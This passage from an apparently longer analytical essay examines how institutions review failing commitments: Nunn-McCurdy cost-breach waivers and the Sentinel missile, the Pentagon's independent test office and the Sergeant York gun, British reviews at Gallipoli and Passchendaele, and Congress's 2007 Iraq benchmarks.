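This is a default to stop with a waiver, because the programme ends unless the Secretary puts his name to specific claims. But the Secretary runs the department that wants the weapon, and the Director of CAPE works for him, so the waiver isn't independently reviewed. Congress doesn't have to approve the waiver either, although it can refuse to fund the programme in a later budget.

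After certifying a programme, the Secretary must restructure it to address the causes of the cost growth and withdraw its most recent milestone approval, which is the Pentagon's permission to enter a stage of development or production. The Pentagon cannot sign new contracts for the programme until the programme has a new approval, unless the official in charge of its approvals decides that a contract is necessary for the restructuring.

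The Pentagon may revise a programme's original baseline only after a critical breach. If it does, later overruns are measured from the higher figure. The waiver therefore lets the programme continue despite the first overrun and raises the cost at which it would next breach the limit.

### How often programmes end

In *Trends in Nunn-McCurdy Cost Breaches for Major Defense Acquisition Programs* (2011), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, counted 74 breaches from 1997 to 2009. They occurred in 47 of the 134 major programmes, and 39 were critical. The Pentagon declined to certify only two programmes, a naval missile-defence system and an armed reconnaissance helicopter. It ended at least five others that had breached, but GAO could not tell whether the breach was the reason.

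Certification has been part of the act since the 1980s, so the presumption of termination added in 2009 mainly made explicit the consequence of not certifying. GAO counted 33 critical breaches from 1997 to 2008, two of which led the Pentagon to end a programme. The Congressional Research Service counted 20 from 2009 to 2015. By 2016 it knew of two programmes that had ended after a critical breach under the new rule, a presidential helicopter and a family of army radios, though the helicopter's breach dated from 2008, before the rule. These numbers are too small to show whether the presumption made the Pentagon more willing to end programmes.

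Of the 37 breaches of both kinds from 2007 to 2015, 20 happened after the weapon had entered production, when the Pentagon had already paid for most of the development. Finishing the weapon can then be the right choice, so a low rate of termination does not prove that the Pentagon is escalating its commitment.

Repeat breaches are harder to excuse. GAO found that 18 of the 47 programmes breached more than once, including a missile-warning satellite system (four times) and the F-35 fighter (three times). Some of these repeats resulted from changes in the law or in the number of units, but managers had clearly not brought costs under control in many programmes that the Pentagon allowed to continue.

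Breaches have become rarer, averaging about 5.7 a year in the 13 years from 1997 and 2.4 a year in the ten years from 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service. Few analysts credit the act for this. Tighter budgets, fewer new programmes and better cost estimates may all have contributed.

### The Sentinel missile

The largest recent test of the law is the Sentinel, a nuclear missile that will replace the Minuteman III, which the Air Force has kept in silos for more than fifty years. In September 2020 the Pentagon approved Sentinel for full development at an estimated cost of $77.7 billion. On 18 January 2024 the Air Force notified Congress of a critical breach, reporting that the unit cost had grown by at least 37%.

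The review took nearly six months. Lloyd Austin, then Secretary of Defense, delegated the certification to William LaPlante, the under secretary in charge of buying weapons, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. On 8 July 2024 the Department of Defense announced that LaPlante had certified all five findings. CAPE now estimated the cost of a modified programme at $140.9 billion, 81% more than in 2020. Without changes, Sentinel was on course to cost about $160 billion, according to Military Times' *US Air Force sees early 2030s rollout for revamped Sentinel nuclear missile* (2026).

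LaPlante took up his post in 2022, so he had not given the 2020 approval. But he decided whether Sentinel could move from one stage to the next, and he worked for the department that wanted it, so he was closer to a successor from within that department than to an outside reviewer. The Pentagon published no report of the review, as Arms Control Today's *Overbudget ICBM Program Survives Review* pointed out, so outsiders could not check how he had reached each finding. The $140.9 billion leaves out the missile's new warhead, which is estimated to cost another $15.9 billion.

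Sentinel breached the law's cost limit before the Pentagon had spent most of the money, so ending it would have saved a great deal. The strongest reason to continue was the weakness of the main alternative, keeping the Minuteman. That missile is old, and the Air Force needs spare parts both to maintain it and to test-fire it every year. But delays to Sentinel may mean keeping the Minuteman until 2050, 14 years longer than planned, according to Military Times' *Sentinel ICBM program hit by software delays, Minuteman extension risks* (2026). The Air Force may therefore have to rely on the Minuteman for years anyway, while also paying for Sentinel.

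Most of the growth came from the launch sites and control centres, not the missile. The original plan assumed the Air Force could reuse much of the Minuteman's infrastructure, but many of the silos turned out to be too old or too expensive to upgrade. In spring 2025 the Air Force decided to build new ones. It now plans 450, and up to 120 could be on land it would have to buy, as Hadley (2026) reported in October in *Air Force May Buy Land for 120 New Sentinel ICBM Silos*. The Air Force has begun an additional environmental review because the one it completed in 2023 was based on the old plan.

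In February 2026 the Air Force expected to finish restructuring Sentinel and win a new milestone approval by the end of the year, and to put the first missiles into service in the early 2030s rather than in 2029 as first planned. GAO reported the same month that the first test flight had slipped by about four years, to March 2028, and that the Air Force and its contractor, Northrop Grumman, still had no final software design or delivery schedule. Defense Daily's *Sentinel Cost Estimate To Be Provided This Summer* reported that General Dale White, who oversees the programme, told senators in the spring that a new cost estimate would be complete by summer. Aviation Week's *USAF Sentinel Design Matures And Tests Continue Ahead Of Key Decision* reported that the figures were still not ready in September.

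### Is certification more than a formality?

Critics of the act think that it mostly produces certifications. *Amend the Nunn McCurdy Act to Improve Congressional Oversight*, a watchdog group's fact sheet, criticises the law for reacting only after costs have risen and for letting the Secretary reinstate a programme whatever its overruns and delays. The record supports the critics, since the presumption of termination has not ended most of the programmes that trigger it.

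One defence of the law is that a breach forces the Pentagon to re-examine the programme. Sentinel partly supports this. The Air Force first reported cost growth of 37%, but the review found 81%, which is presumably more accurate. The review also traced the problem to the silos and led to a restructuring. GAO, which is usually critical of Sentinel, described the loss of milestone approval as an opportunity for the Air Force to correct the programme's mistakes.

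However, a new estimate is only valuable if someone might act on it. The Pentagon announced the 81% figure and the decision to continue on the same day. The Air Force and its contractors also kept working on the missile, launch systems and command centres throughout the restructuring, while the programme lacked approval. The U.S. Air Force's *Delivering deterrence* (2026) presents this as a strength. Some of the work was probably sensible, since idle engineers are expensive. But the more the Air Force builds before the new decision, the closer the programme will be to completion when officials make it.

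The new baseline could matter more than any of this. If the Pentagon sets it at $140.9 billion and buys the same number of missiles, Sentinel's cost could grow to about $176 billion, more than twice the 2020 estimate, before it reached the critical threshold again. A higher baseline is reasonable if it reflects what the weapon costs, because a threshold the programme is already known to have passed gives no warning. But Congress could keep the 2020 figure as a second reference point and require each later certification to explain the growth since then.

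Another change would be to let someone outside the department that wants the weapon decide on the waiver. Congress is the obvious choice, though members whose states host missile bases or suppliers would have their own reasons to vote yes. A smaller reform would be to publish the reasoning behind each finding, with secret details removed. A Secretary who knows that critics will read his comparison of alternatives has more reason to compare them seriously.

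### The test office and the Sergeant York gun

Nunn-McCurdy applies to cost overruns, so it does not cover a weapon that stays within its budget but doesn't work. Before 1983 the armed services largely tested their own weapons and reported the results. That year Congress created the position of Director of Operational Test and Evaluation to provide an independent assessment. The director is a civilian nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate, and reports to the Secretary of Defense and to Congress, not to the officials who buy weapons.

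The services still run most of the tests. The director approves the test plans for major weapons and assesses the results. Before a weapon goes into full production, he has to report whether the testing was adequate and whether the weapon is effective and suitable for combat. Operational tests put ordinary soldiers in conditions as close to combat as possible, because a weapon that performs well for engineers on a test range may fail when a tired crew uses it against an opponent trying to avoid being hit.

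The test office's director cannot stop a weapon. Like a clinical trial's monitoring committee, the director gives advice, and the Secretary of Defense decides. But the director's reports also go to Congress, which funds the weapon, so Congress will know if the Secretary goes ahead with one that failed its tests.

The office's first prominent case was the Sergeant York, an anti-aircraft gun meant to protect the Army's tanks from helicopters and low-flying planes. To save time and money, Ford Aerospace combined existing parts, including a tank chassis, twin 40-millimetre guns and a radar derived from the one in the F-16 fighter. The Army planned to buy 618. The radar had trouble telling helicopters from clutter on the ground, and while the gun was being developed, Soviet helicopters acquired missiles that could hit tanks from beyond the gun's range.

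Caspar Weinberger, then Secretary of Defense, held back further production until the gun had gone through realistic tests. The new office assessed these tests, which took place in the spring of 1985. On 27 August Weinberger cancelled the gun. The Pentagon had spent about $1.8 billion on it and would have needed roughly $3 billion more. Weinberger said the gun's marginal improvements over existing weapons were not worth the additional cost.

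Weinberger ignored the $1.8 billion already spent and compared the remaining $3 billion with what it would buy. His decision combined staged funding with independent review, because he withheld the money until the test results arrived and people outside the Army judged them. The test office's own contribution is less clear. It got its first director only in 1985, and years of attacks on the gun by journalists and members of Congress had made it easier to cancel. The tests did give Weinberger evidence that the Army could not easily dismiss.

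### The staff cuts of 2025

In May 2025 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of Defense, ordered the office to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader. It had employed 94 people and used a larger number of contractors, whom the order removed. Hegseth said an internal review had found redundant work that the law did not require and that slowed the delivery of weapons. The Pentagon expected to save more than $300 million a year.

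The Pentagon gave duplication as its reason for the cuts. The services have their own test organizations, and a second layer of review takes time. Cutting the office would have done little harm if it had mostly repeated their testing. But the services' testers answer to the services that want the weapons, which was the problem Congress set out to solve in 1983. Senator Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Armed Services Committee, warned that too few experts would remain to oversee important programmes. Press reports linked the timing of the cuts to the office's plan to oversee tests of Golden Dome, the administration's planned missile-defence system.

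Cancelling the Sergeant York avoided about $3 billion of spending, or roughly ten years of the saving Hegseth expected, before adjusting for forty years of inflation. One such case a decade could therefore pay for the old office. Cases that clear are rare, though, and some would probably have come to light without the office. Its reports can also lead to repairs instead of cancellations, and the value of repairs is harder to measure.

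Hegseth's order could not remove the duties Congress had written into law. The office must still approve test plans and report on major weapons before full production, but with about half its former staff and without its contractors. It can do this by examining each programme less closely or by relying more on the services' analysis. Either would make its reports less independent, though they would look much the same from outside.

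AI makes the shortage of testers more serious because AI-enabled and autonomous systems take unusual expertise to test. The office issued a manual on their operational testing in December 2024. A gun that passed its tests in 1985 would have changed little a year later, but the supplier of an AI model may replace it several times a year. Each new version can fail in situations that the previous one handled well, so the Pentagon needs to test it again. The office's procedures suit a weapon that the Pentagon tests thoroughly once, before full production. A commercial model that staff use through a software subscription may never have such a stage, and unless the office has chosen to oversee it, the people who bought it may also be the ones who test it.

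## British wartime reviews at Gallipoli in 1915 and in Flanders in 1917

A government at war has to judge a failing operation while the fighting goes on, and the officers who know most about the operation are usually the ones running it. Britain faced this problem twice in the First World War. In October 1915 it sent a general who had played no part in the Gallipoli campaign to judge whether the army should stay there, and he advised leaving. In July 1917 ministers approved an offensive in Flanders, in Belgium, on condition that it did not become a long battle with heavy casualties. The offensive continued even after it had become one.

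### Hamilton's estimate

British, French, Australian and New Zealand troops landed on the Gallipoli peninsula, in Ottoman Turkey, in April 1915. Their task was to help the navy through the Dardanelles, the straits leading towards the capital, Constantinople. By October they held only narrow strips of coast, at Helles in the south and at Anzac and Suvla further north.

On 11 October 1915 Lord Kitchener, the Secretary of State for War, asked the commander, Sir Ian Hamilton, how many men he would lose in an evacuation. Hamilton first guessed 35% to 45% of the force, but he sent his staff's higher figure of 50%. Gallipoli Association's *12 October 1915* quotes his reason, "their shot best suits my views on the issue". He later wrote that evacuation had been "unthinkable" to him, according to NZETC's *The History of the Canterbury Regiment, N.Z.E.F. 1914*. So the government got this estimate from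 the general with the most to lose from stopping.

The government recalled Hamilton on 16 October. Sir William Birdwood, who had commanded the Anzac corps since the landing, took over temporarily, and Kitchener asked for his view. On 21 October Birdwood proposed expanding the campaign by landing a large new force on the Asian side of the straits while holding the Turks on the peninsula.

### Monro's inspection

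Sir Charles Monro, the permanent replacement, had been commanding an army in France. According to his official despatch (Monro, 1916), his orders were to advise "on purely military grounds" whether to evacuate or attack again, and to estimate the troops needed to capture the peninsula, keep the straits open and take Constantinople. The estimate was useful because it would tell ministers how many troops they needed to continue. But Kitchener didn't say how many would be too many, so ministers could still argue about that once they had the estimate.

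Monro took command on 28 October, visited all three footholds on 30 October and recommended evacuation the next day. His argument did not depend on the campaign's past losses or spending. The Turks overlooked nearly all of the army's trenches and could shell every beach that supplied them. The troops were sick, short of competent officers and unable to rest out of range. He thought even a successful advance would not much improve the army's position and would leave Constantinople out of reach. Meanwhile the Turks could hold the peninsula with a small force and send the rest of their men elsewhere.

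Winston Churchill, who had been the campaign's leading advocate in government, later mocked the speed of Monro's review with the phrase "He came, he saw, he capitulated", quoted in the Gallipoli Association's *30 October 1915*. Commodore Roger Keyes, the naval chief of staff in the area, complained that Monro had spent about half an hour near the beach at each landing place and that Monro's chief of staff had never gone ashore, according to the Gallipoli Association's *03 December 1915*. Keyes also said that Monro had ignored the generals with experience of Gallipoli, who opposed leaving.

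This second charge is mostly wrong. On Kitchener's instructions, Monro consulted his three corps commanders before confirming his advice. Bean (1917), in *Charles E W Bean, Diaries, AWM38 3DRL 606/238/1*, preserves Birdwood's evidence on this to the Dardanelles Commission, the official inquiry into the campaign. Sir Julian Byng thought evacuation advisable and Sir Francis Davies agreed with Monro, but Birdwood opposed evacuation. Byng and Davies had arrived in August, while Birdwood had landed with his men in April. Staw would have predicted that the commander with the longest attachment to the campaign would want to continue, but Birdwood also knew the ground best.

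By the standard for reviewers set out earlier, Monro was independent of the campaign's sponsors but perhaps not neutral about the campaign itself. Many senior officers in France regarded Gallipoli as a drain on the main front, and his despatch recommended moving the troops to "a more useful theatre". His possible bias would be a serious objection if his advice had been the only evidence for leaving.

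### Kitchener and the Cabinet resist

Monro reported to Kitchener, one of the campaign's sponsors. On 3 November Kitchener telegraphed Birdwood that he would "absolutely refuse to sign orders for evacuation". He replaced Monro with Birdwood as commander and sent Monro to Salonika in Greece. He also asked for plans to land at the neck of the peninsula, near Bulair, while the navy attacked the straits again. Keyes had just been in London arguing for the naval attack.

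Birdwood disliked the Bulair plan and disliked Monro's removal even more. He told the commission that the government had sent Monro out for an honest opinion and should not take away his command for giving it. Birdwood disagreed with Monro, and nothing in the procedure required him to protect Monro. He still asked Kitchener to leave Monro in place, and he never published the order appointing himself as the replacement. Bean records that when the commission asked whether Kitchener had removed Monro for recommending evacuation, Birdwood answered that "it comes to that".

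Kitchener changed his mind within a day. On 4 November he told Birdwood to plan secretly how to evacuate the troops. Birdwood testified that Kitchener said in the telegram that he was doing this because he now feared the navy would not risk another attempt. Kitchener had lost his alternative to evacuation before he left London to see Gallipoli. On 22 November, after his visit, he recommended evacuating Anzac and Suvla but keeping Helles.

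The army's General Staff in London reached the same conclusion separately. In a memorandum that the Gallipoli Association's *22 November 1915* quotes, the staff accepted that evacuation might lose 50,000 men, but noted that staying through the winter would also lose men to battle and sickness. Counting both, it expected an immediate withdrawal to leave the Allies 140,000 stronger on the Western Front by spring. A sponsor should likewise weigh the losses from stopping against the losses from continuing.

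The Cabinet still hesitated, and on 2 December Kitchener telegraphed that ministers felt strongly against even a partial evacuation because of its "political consequences". He asked Monro whether four fresh divisions from Salonika could improve the position at Suvla. Monro replied the next day that an attack there had no reasonable chance of success. On 7 December the Cabinet decided to evacuate Anzac and Suvla but keep Helles, partly because the navy wanted to restrict German submarines in the straits. According to the Gallipoli Association's *08 December 1915*, the decision came five weeks after Monro's original advice to evacuate.

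The delay kept the troops at Gallipoli through a storm in late November that brought floods and then a blizzard. Monro reported 200 deaths from exposure and more than 10,000 sick evacuated in early December. The eventual withdrawal took about twelve days from the order, so the government could probably have evacuated most of the men before the storm if it had accepted his first telegram. The Dardanelles Commission found that the evacuation was justified and was surprised at the delay, according to a newspaper report, Dominion's *Second Dardanelles Report* (1919).

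### Forecast and actual losses

The army withdrew about 83,000 men from Anzac and Suvla, finishing on the night of 19 December. Orders to leave Helles followed on 28 December, and the last men embarked early on 9 January 1916. The table compares the forecasts with what happened.

| Source of the estimate | Date | Expected losses |
|---|---|---|
| Hamilton's own guess | 12 October | 35% to 45% of the force |
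| Hamilton's staff, the figure he sent | 12 October | 50% of the force |
| Monro | About 31 October | 30% to 40%, or about 40,000 men |
| General Staff in London | 22 November | Up to 50,000 men |
| What happened on the final nights | December and January | A handful of casualties |

Monro's estimate that a withdrawal would lose about 40,000 men comes from a hostile 1923 account, *The Imperishable Story* (Papers Past), which attributes it to his own statements. If the figure is accurate, he advised leaving even though he expected losses on that scale.

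Everyone had overestimated the losses an evacuation would bring, but they were not necessarily careless. Monro credited the success to good luck as well as organization, and the weather could easily have turned. At Helles, rising seas washed away one of the piers during the last night. The forecasters were also estimating losses for an operation nobody had yet planned. One early plan had the troops fighting their way back to the beaches in stages. The plan the army adopted, by Brigadier-General Cyril Brudenell White, relied on concealment, with units thinning out over several nights while everything visible to the Turks went on as usual. If Kitchener had asked for a detailed withdrawal plan in October, before asking for an estimate of losses, the Cabinet might have had a much lower figure to discuss.

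Keeping Helles also led to casualties. Shelling there increased after the other withdrawals, and a heavy bombardment on 7 January, two days before the evacuation ended, killed 58 men and wounded 106.

### The condition on the Flanders offensive

In 1917 Sir Douglas Haig, who commanded the British armies in France and Belgium, proposed to attack near Ypres, take the ridge around the village of Passchendaele and then advance towards the Belgian coast. David Lloyd George, who had become prime minister in December 1916, doubted that the plan would work.

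Lloyd George had already reminded Haig in May that the War Cabinet, the small group of ministers who directed the war, supported him only if the French also played "their full part", according to Canada's official history, *Canadian Expeditionary Force*. Mutinies then spread through the French army and left it unable to do so, but the War Cabinet didn't treat its support as having lapsed. In June it set up a War Policy Committee of Lloyd George, Lord Curzon, Lord Milner and the South African general Jan Smuts. The Conservative leader, Andrew Bonar Law, acted as a member without formally being one.

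The committee called Haig to London. According to *This Day In History*, he told ministers on 19 June that Germany was close to exhaustion and that one more great effort could win the war that year. Sir William Robertson, the head of the General Staff and the government's chief military adviser, had his own doubts. He backed Haig anyway, partly because he trusted the prime minister even less, according to HistoryNet.

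*The Horror of Passchendaele* (2012) calls the War Cabinet's approval of the Flanders offensive "reluctant and conditional". A history published by Penguin quotes the Cabinet's statement of 20 July that the offensive must "on no account" become "protracted, costly and indecisive operations" like those on the Somme in 1916. If the results did not justify the effort and the losses, ministers would re-examine the whole matter. The alternative they had in mind was an attack on Austria-Hungary through Italy with British support.

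Ministers set this stop rule before the battle began on 31 July. But it left open almost everything that the executives in Boulding and colleagues' study had been able to exploit in their own rules. Ministers gave no casualty limit, no line on the map and no date. Their only reference point was the Somme, where Britain and its empire had suffered about 420,000 casualties in four and a half months. In Flanders they suffered roughly a quarter of a million in a little over three months, so even in November a general could have argued that it had not become another Somme.

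Ministers may have added a second safeguard. According to an unsigned account on the website Weapons and Warfare, Lloyd George approved only the first step of Haig's plan and required him to return to the War Cabinet before taking any others. If so, this was staged funding, but the first stage had no end date. That stage was to capture the ridge, and the army was still fighting for it in November, so Haig could continue all autumn without having to ask again.

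### August to November

By 10 August 1917 the War Policy Committee had concluded that reports of falling German morale were untrue, that the French armies were exhausted and that Britain could not replace heavy casualties indefinitely. It favoured the Italian plan. By mid-August Maurice Hankey, the War Cabinet's secretary, thought that the attack would not be worth its losses and that the promised re-examination was due.

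Ministers discussed the Flanders offensive when Haig came to London on 4 September 1917, and Lloyd George argued for shifting resources to Italy. The Allies agreed to send some heavy guns there, but Haig left with permission to continue. In better weather in late September and early October, the army gained ground in limited attacks, which gave him evidence that the offensive was working. Heavy rain then returned, and the fighting went on until 10 November. A vague stop rule is hard to apply to such a mixed record, because each side can cite the part that supports its case.

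The War Cabinet itself judged whether its condition had been met, and it depended on the army for the facts. Haig reported on the battle, and Robertson advised ministers on the reports. After Gallipoli, Robertson had insisted that the head of the General Staff should be the government's only adviser on operations, which excluded outside opinions like Monro's. Robertson did not always agree with Haig. After the first day of the Somme he had written secretly to Haig's chief of staff in favour of a more cautious approach, according to 1914-1918-online. But ministers couldn't use doubts that he kept within the army.

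In October Lloyd George sought a second opinion from Lord French and Sir Henry Wilson, who both disagreed with Haig and Robertson. A review of Lloyd George's memoirs in The Spectator (1934) pointed out that Haig had replaced French as commander, and that Wilson, described in a passage it quoted as "looking for a job", got Robertson's a few months later. Their advice may have been right, but Haig's supporters had no reason to accept it. The advice also came when the offensive had only about a month left.

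### Could ministers have stopped it?

Historians disagree about how far ministers tried to stop the battle. Robin Prior and Trevor Wilson argue that ministers had the authority to stop it and share the blame for failing to do so. The Penguin book also says that Lloyd George and the War Policy Committee opposed the offensive throughout but "failed to act". *The Horror of Passchendaele* says that Lloyd George did act, though indirectly, by lobbying the French for the Italian plan almost as soon as the War Cabinet had given its consent.

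The case for the ministers is mostly political. Lloyd George was a Liberal who governed with Conservative votes, and many Conservatives, much of the press and the king trusted the generals more than they trusted him. An order to Haig to stop might have led him and Robertson to resign and brought down the government. In his memoirs Lloyd George also accused the generals of keeping important facts from ministers, including how little the French thought of the plan.

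The second defence is weaker than the first. By mid-August ministers had their own committee's report and their secretary's opinion, so they knew enough to hold the re-examination they had promised. Stopping the battle was politically dangerous, but a formal review would have reduced the danger. The prime minister would have been an amateur overruling his generals if he had stopped it on his own initiative, but he would have had a better answer to his critics if he had applied a published threshold, with a date that Haig had accepted in July.

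### The two procedures compared

| | Gallipoli, 1915 | Flanders, 1917 |
|---|---|---|
| Criterion | None in advance, but a specific question: leave, or attack again with how many men? | No "protracted, costly and indecisive" battle, without figures or a date |
| Reviewer | A general from outside the campaign | The ministers who had approved the offensive |
| Source of information | Monro's inspection, three corps commanders, Kitchener's visit, the General Staff | Mainly Haig's reports, with Robertson's advice |
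| Alternative on offer | Use of the troops in France or elsewhere | An attack through Italy |
| Result | Evacuation, five weeks after the advice for Anzac and Suvla | Fighting until November |

Gallipoli had no stop rule, yet the campaign ended sooner after its review than the Flanders offensive, which had one. At Gallipoli, one named officer had to answer a question, and ministers then had to accept or reject his answer. In Flanders, nobody had to say by a set date whether the condition for continuing still held, so the attack continued by default while ministers put off the question. They could have reversed that default by letting Haig's authority expire at the end of August unless they renewed it.

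The army's own preferences may explain the two outcomes as much as the review procedures do. In 1915 the General Staff wanted to leave Gallipoli and send the men to France. In 1917 Haig and Robertson opposed the Italian plan. Both times Britain did what its leading soldiers wanted, leaving Gallipoli and continuing in Flanders. Two cases are too few to separate this explanation from the effect of the review.

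If a sponsor delays a review for long enough, the alternative may disappear. In 1917 the alternative to the Flanders offensive was an attack through Italy. It became less attractive in September, when the Italians went over to the defensive, and in late October a German and Austrian attack broke their front, so Britain had to send divisions to rescue them. At Gallipoli the alternative remained open, since the troops were as useful in France in December 1915 as they had been in October.

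### Leaders who did not start the war

Britain replaced its general at Gallipoli in 1915, but H. H. Asquith, who was prime minister when the campaign began, stayed in office until Lloyd George succeeded him in December 1916. *The Decider's Dilemma* (Croco, 2011), a political science study of leadership changes during war, defines a leader as culpable if he was in power when the war began, or came to power later but had a political connection to a leader who was. By this definition Lloyd George would probably count as culpable, because he had sat in the Cabinet that entered the war in 1914.

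Using a data set built for the study, Croco found that domestic audiences punish culpable leaders who lose but not other leaders who lose. Culpable leaders were also more likely to achieve favourable outcomes. In *Peace at What Price?*, a later book that adds case studies, Croco argues that the threat of punishment leads culpable leaders to fight their wars very differently.

Suppose that settling a war now would leave a country 20 units worse off. Fighting on has a 20% chance of a victory that leaves it 50 better off and an 80% chance of a defeat that leaves it 60 worse off, which averages 0.2 × 50 − 0.8 × 60 = −38. The country should settle. But a leader who will lose office after anything short of victory has a 20% chance of keeping it if he fights and no chance if he settles. He may already understand the figures, so better information would not change his decision. A successor whom voters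 will forgive either way can decide by comparing −20 with −38.

The finding that culpable leaders get better outcomes doesn't show that they were right to persist, because a war's losses can outweigh the gains from a favourable outcome. The finding may also reflect differences in the wars these leaders fight. Leaders tend to start wars they expect to win, while successors often inherit wars that are going badly, sometimes because those wars brought down their predecessors. Researchers can't assign leaders to wars at random, and statistical controls only partly correct for these differences.

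Prorok (2016), in *Leader Incentives and Civil War Outcomes*, studied pairs of state and rebel leaders from 1980 to 2011 and found that leaders who feared punishment tended to keep fighting instead of negotiating. In her dissertation, she calls this gambling for resurrection, in which a leader extends a losing war in the hope of turning it round. The pressure to gamble is probably stronger in civil wars, where the losing side may face prison or death, than for a prime minister who risks losing an election.

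*Ending the Korean War* (Stanley, 2009) argues that wars become stuck because leaders prefer to continue, lack accurate information or have trapped themselves, and that a change in the governing coalition often frees them. *Paths to Peace* (Stanley, 2009) tests this with statistics on wars between states since 1862, and also argues that longer wars are harder to end because the domestic obstacles become part of a country's institutions. Stanley's account fits the Flanders offensive less well, since Lloyd George's new government approved the attack only seven months after taking office.

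Korea is Stanley's main case. Dwight Eisenhower succeeded Harry Truman as US president in January 1953, Joseph Stalin died in March, and the two sides signed an armistice in July. Stalin's death is useful evidence because the course of the war did not cause it, much as a bank's performance did not cause its chief executive's retirement in Sarkar and colleagues' study. But it is a single event, and it came within weeks of Eisenhower taking office, so it is hard to separate their effects.

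A rival explanation comes from the historian Geoffrey Blainey, who, as Slantchev sets out in a review of Stanley's book, thought that wars begin when states disagree about their relative strength and end when they have learned the truth from combat. On this view, a new leader may make peace because three years of fighting have made the states' relative strength clear, and the old leader might have done the same a few months later. A test would have to compare leaders who had seen the same evidence and differed only in whether they had started the war. Staw could arrange such a comparison with students, but nobody can do so with governments.

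## The benchmarks for the Iraq war in 2007

In May 2007 the US Congress attached conditions to the Iraq war, as Britain's War Cabinet had done before the Flanders offensive of 1917, but Congress was much more specific. It listed 18 benchmarks for the Iraqi government, set dates for assessing them, and asked outsiders as well as the president to do the assessing. The outsiders found that Iraq had failed to meet most of the benchmarks. The United States stayed anyway, and violence in Iraq then fell steeply.

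### From withdrawal dates to benchmarks

US-led forces invaded Iraq in 2003 and overthrew Saddam Hussein. By 2006 Sunni and Shia Arabs were killing one another in large numbers, and in January 2007 President George W. Bush announced that he would send more troops, a policy known as the surge. He expected lower violence to give Iraqi politicians time to agree on how to share power and oil money. The last of more than 30,000 extra troops arrived in June.

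Congress, which the Democrats now controlled, first passed a war funding bill with a timeline for withdrawal. Bush vetoed it, and the bill's supporters lacked the two-thirds majority to override him. According to WordDisk's *U.S. Troop Readiness, Veterans' Care, Katrina Recovery, and Iraq Accountability Appropriations Act*, the Pentagon could keep fighting for a while on money from an earlier act, so Congress couldn't expect the delay alone to make him accept a timeline.

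The replacement, U.S. Congress' *U.S. Troop Readiness, Veterans' Care, Katrina Recovery, and Iraq Accountability Appropriations Act* (2007), became law on 25 May as Public Law 110-28. It funded the war until 30 September and contained 18 benchmarks instead of withdrawal dates. Eight concerned legislation and political rights, such as a law on sharing oil revenue, nine concerned security, such as ending militia control of local policing, and one required the Iraqi government to allocate and spend $10 billion on reconstruction.

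GAO's *Securing, Stabilizing, and Rebuilding Iraq* (2007) traces these benchmarks to commitments that Iraqi leaders had made from June 2006 onwards, most of which were older than the surge strategy. Congress did not design the benchmarks to test that strategy.

The law asked three assessors three different questions.

| Assessor | Question | Due |
|---|---|---|
| The president | Is Iraq making satisfactory progress towards each benchmark? | 15 July and 15 September |
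| GAO, Congress's auditor | Has Iraq met each benchmark? | 1 September |
| An independent commission | Can Iraq's army and police take over the country's security? | Within 120 days |

### What failure would have cost

Under the law, US strategy in Iraq "shall be conditioned on the Iraqi Government meeting benchmarks". No clause required troops to leave if Iraq failed to meet them, although the wording resembles a stop rule. If the president judged progress on a benchmark unsatisfactory, he had to describe any changes to his strategy. The White House's *Initial Iraq Benchmark Assessment Report* (2007) gave eight benchmarks an unsatisfactory or mixed score and concluded in each case that the strategy needed no revision.

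The law did tie some money to progress. According to the Congressional Research Service (2008), Iraq stood to lose $1.5 billion in Economic Support Funds, a form of civilian aid. The United States had committed nearly $370 billion to Iraq over the previous four years, so the penalty equaled about six days of average spending. It would also have taken aid from Iraq's ministries and provinces, which the benchmarks were meant to strengthen, while military operations continued as before.

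The president could waive the penalty by sending Congress a certification, so, as with Nunn-McCurdy certification, the executive that wanted to continue could excuse the failure. Bush's *Memorandum on Waiver of Limitation on Obligation and Expenditure of $642.5 Million* (2007) released the first part of the money. The White House's *Waiver of Limitation on Obligation and Expenditure of $1,051.6 Million* (2007) released the rest on 28 September. The two waivers total about $1.7 billion, more than the Congressional Research Service's figure, so the penalty apparently never took effect.

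The expiry date of the war funding gave Congress a stronger lever. The money ran out on 30 September, weeks after the assessments were due, so the law came close to staged funding that stops by default. But members were reluctant to use it. In the Senate debate, published by govinfo, one senator called the benchmarks "toothless" and possibly counterproductive, yet refused to cut off money for troops "in harm's way". Withholding the next payment from a product line puts nobody in danger, but Congress would have been withholding money from soldiers who were already fighting, and it had no agreed plan for bringing them home.

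### How the White House and GAO scored the benchmarks

In July the White House judged progress satisfactory on eight benchmarks, unsatisfactory on six and mixed on two. For the remaining two, an amnesty law and a militia disarmament law, officials argued that the conditions for success did not yet exist. In September GAO found that Iraq had met three benchmarks, partly met four and failed to meet 11. The table compares the two sets of scores.

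| White House score in July | GAO: met | GAO: partly met | GAO: not met |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfactory (8) | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Mixed (2) | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Unsatisfactory (6) | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Conditions not present (2) | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The White House and GAO largely agreed on where Iraq was doing better and worse. GAO gave at least partial credit to seven of the eight benchmarks that the White House had found satisfactory, and to none of the other ten. GAO counted only three benchmarks as met, mostly because White House officials had asked whether the trend since January was positive and "tracking toward satisfactory accomplishment" in the near term, not whether each benchmark had been met.

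The White House and GAO clearly disagreed on only one benchmark, the review of Iraq's constitution. The legislature had formed a review committee, which had proposed some amendments but had not settled the powers of the presidency and the regions or the status of the disputed city of Kirkuk. The White House called this satisfactory progress because the committee existed and was working. GAO would have given partial credit only after the legislature had voted on the amendments, and would have counted the benchmark as met only after the country had also held any referendum that followed.

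The benchmark on spending $10 billion for reconstruction shows how loosely officials could apply a progress standard. They scored it as satisfactory because the finance ministry was releasing money to other ministries and the provinces. In the same passage they predicted that Iraq would miss the benchmark's requirement to spend the full $10 billion by the end of the year. GAO pointed out that releasing money was not the same as spending it. By mid-July the central ministries had spent about $1.5 billion, or 24% of their capital budgets, and GAO scored the benchmark as partly met.

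The White House and GAO disagreed about the evidence on sectarian violence, meaning killings between Sunni and Shia, rather than about the standard for judging it. The White House cited military data showing a decline since February. GAO replied that nobody can reliably count sectarian killings without knowing the killers' motives, and that daily attacks on civilians had stayed about level for six months. After the Pentagon objected to GAO's draft and supplied more information, GAO kept its "not met" rating on this benchmark but raised the benchmarks on Iraqi brigades in Baghdad and safe havens for armed groups to "partly met".

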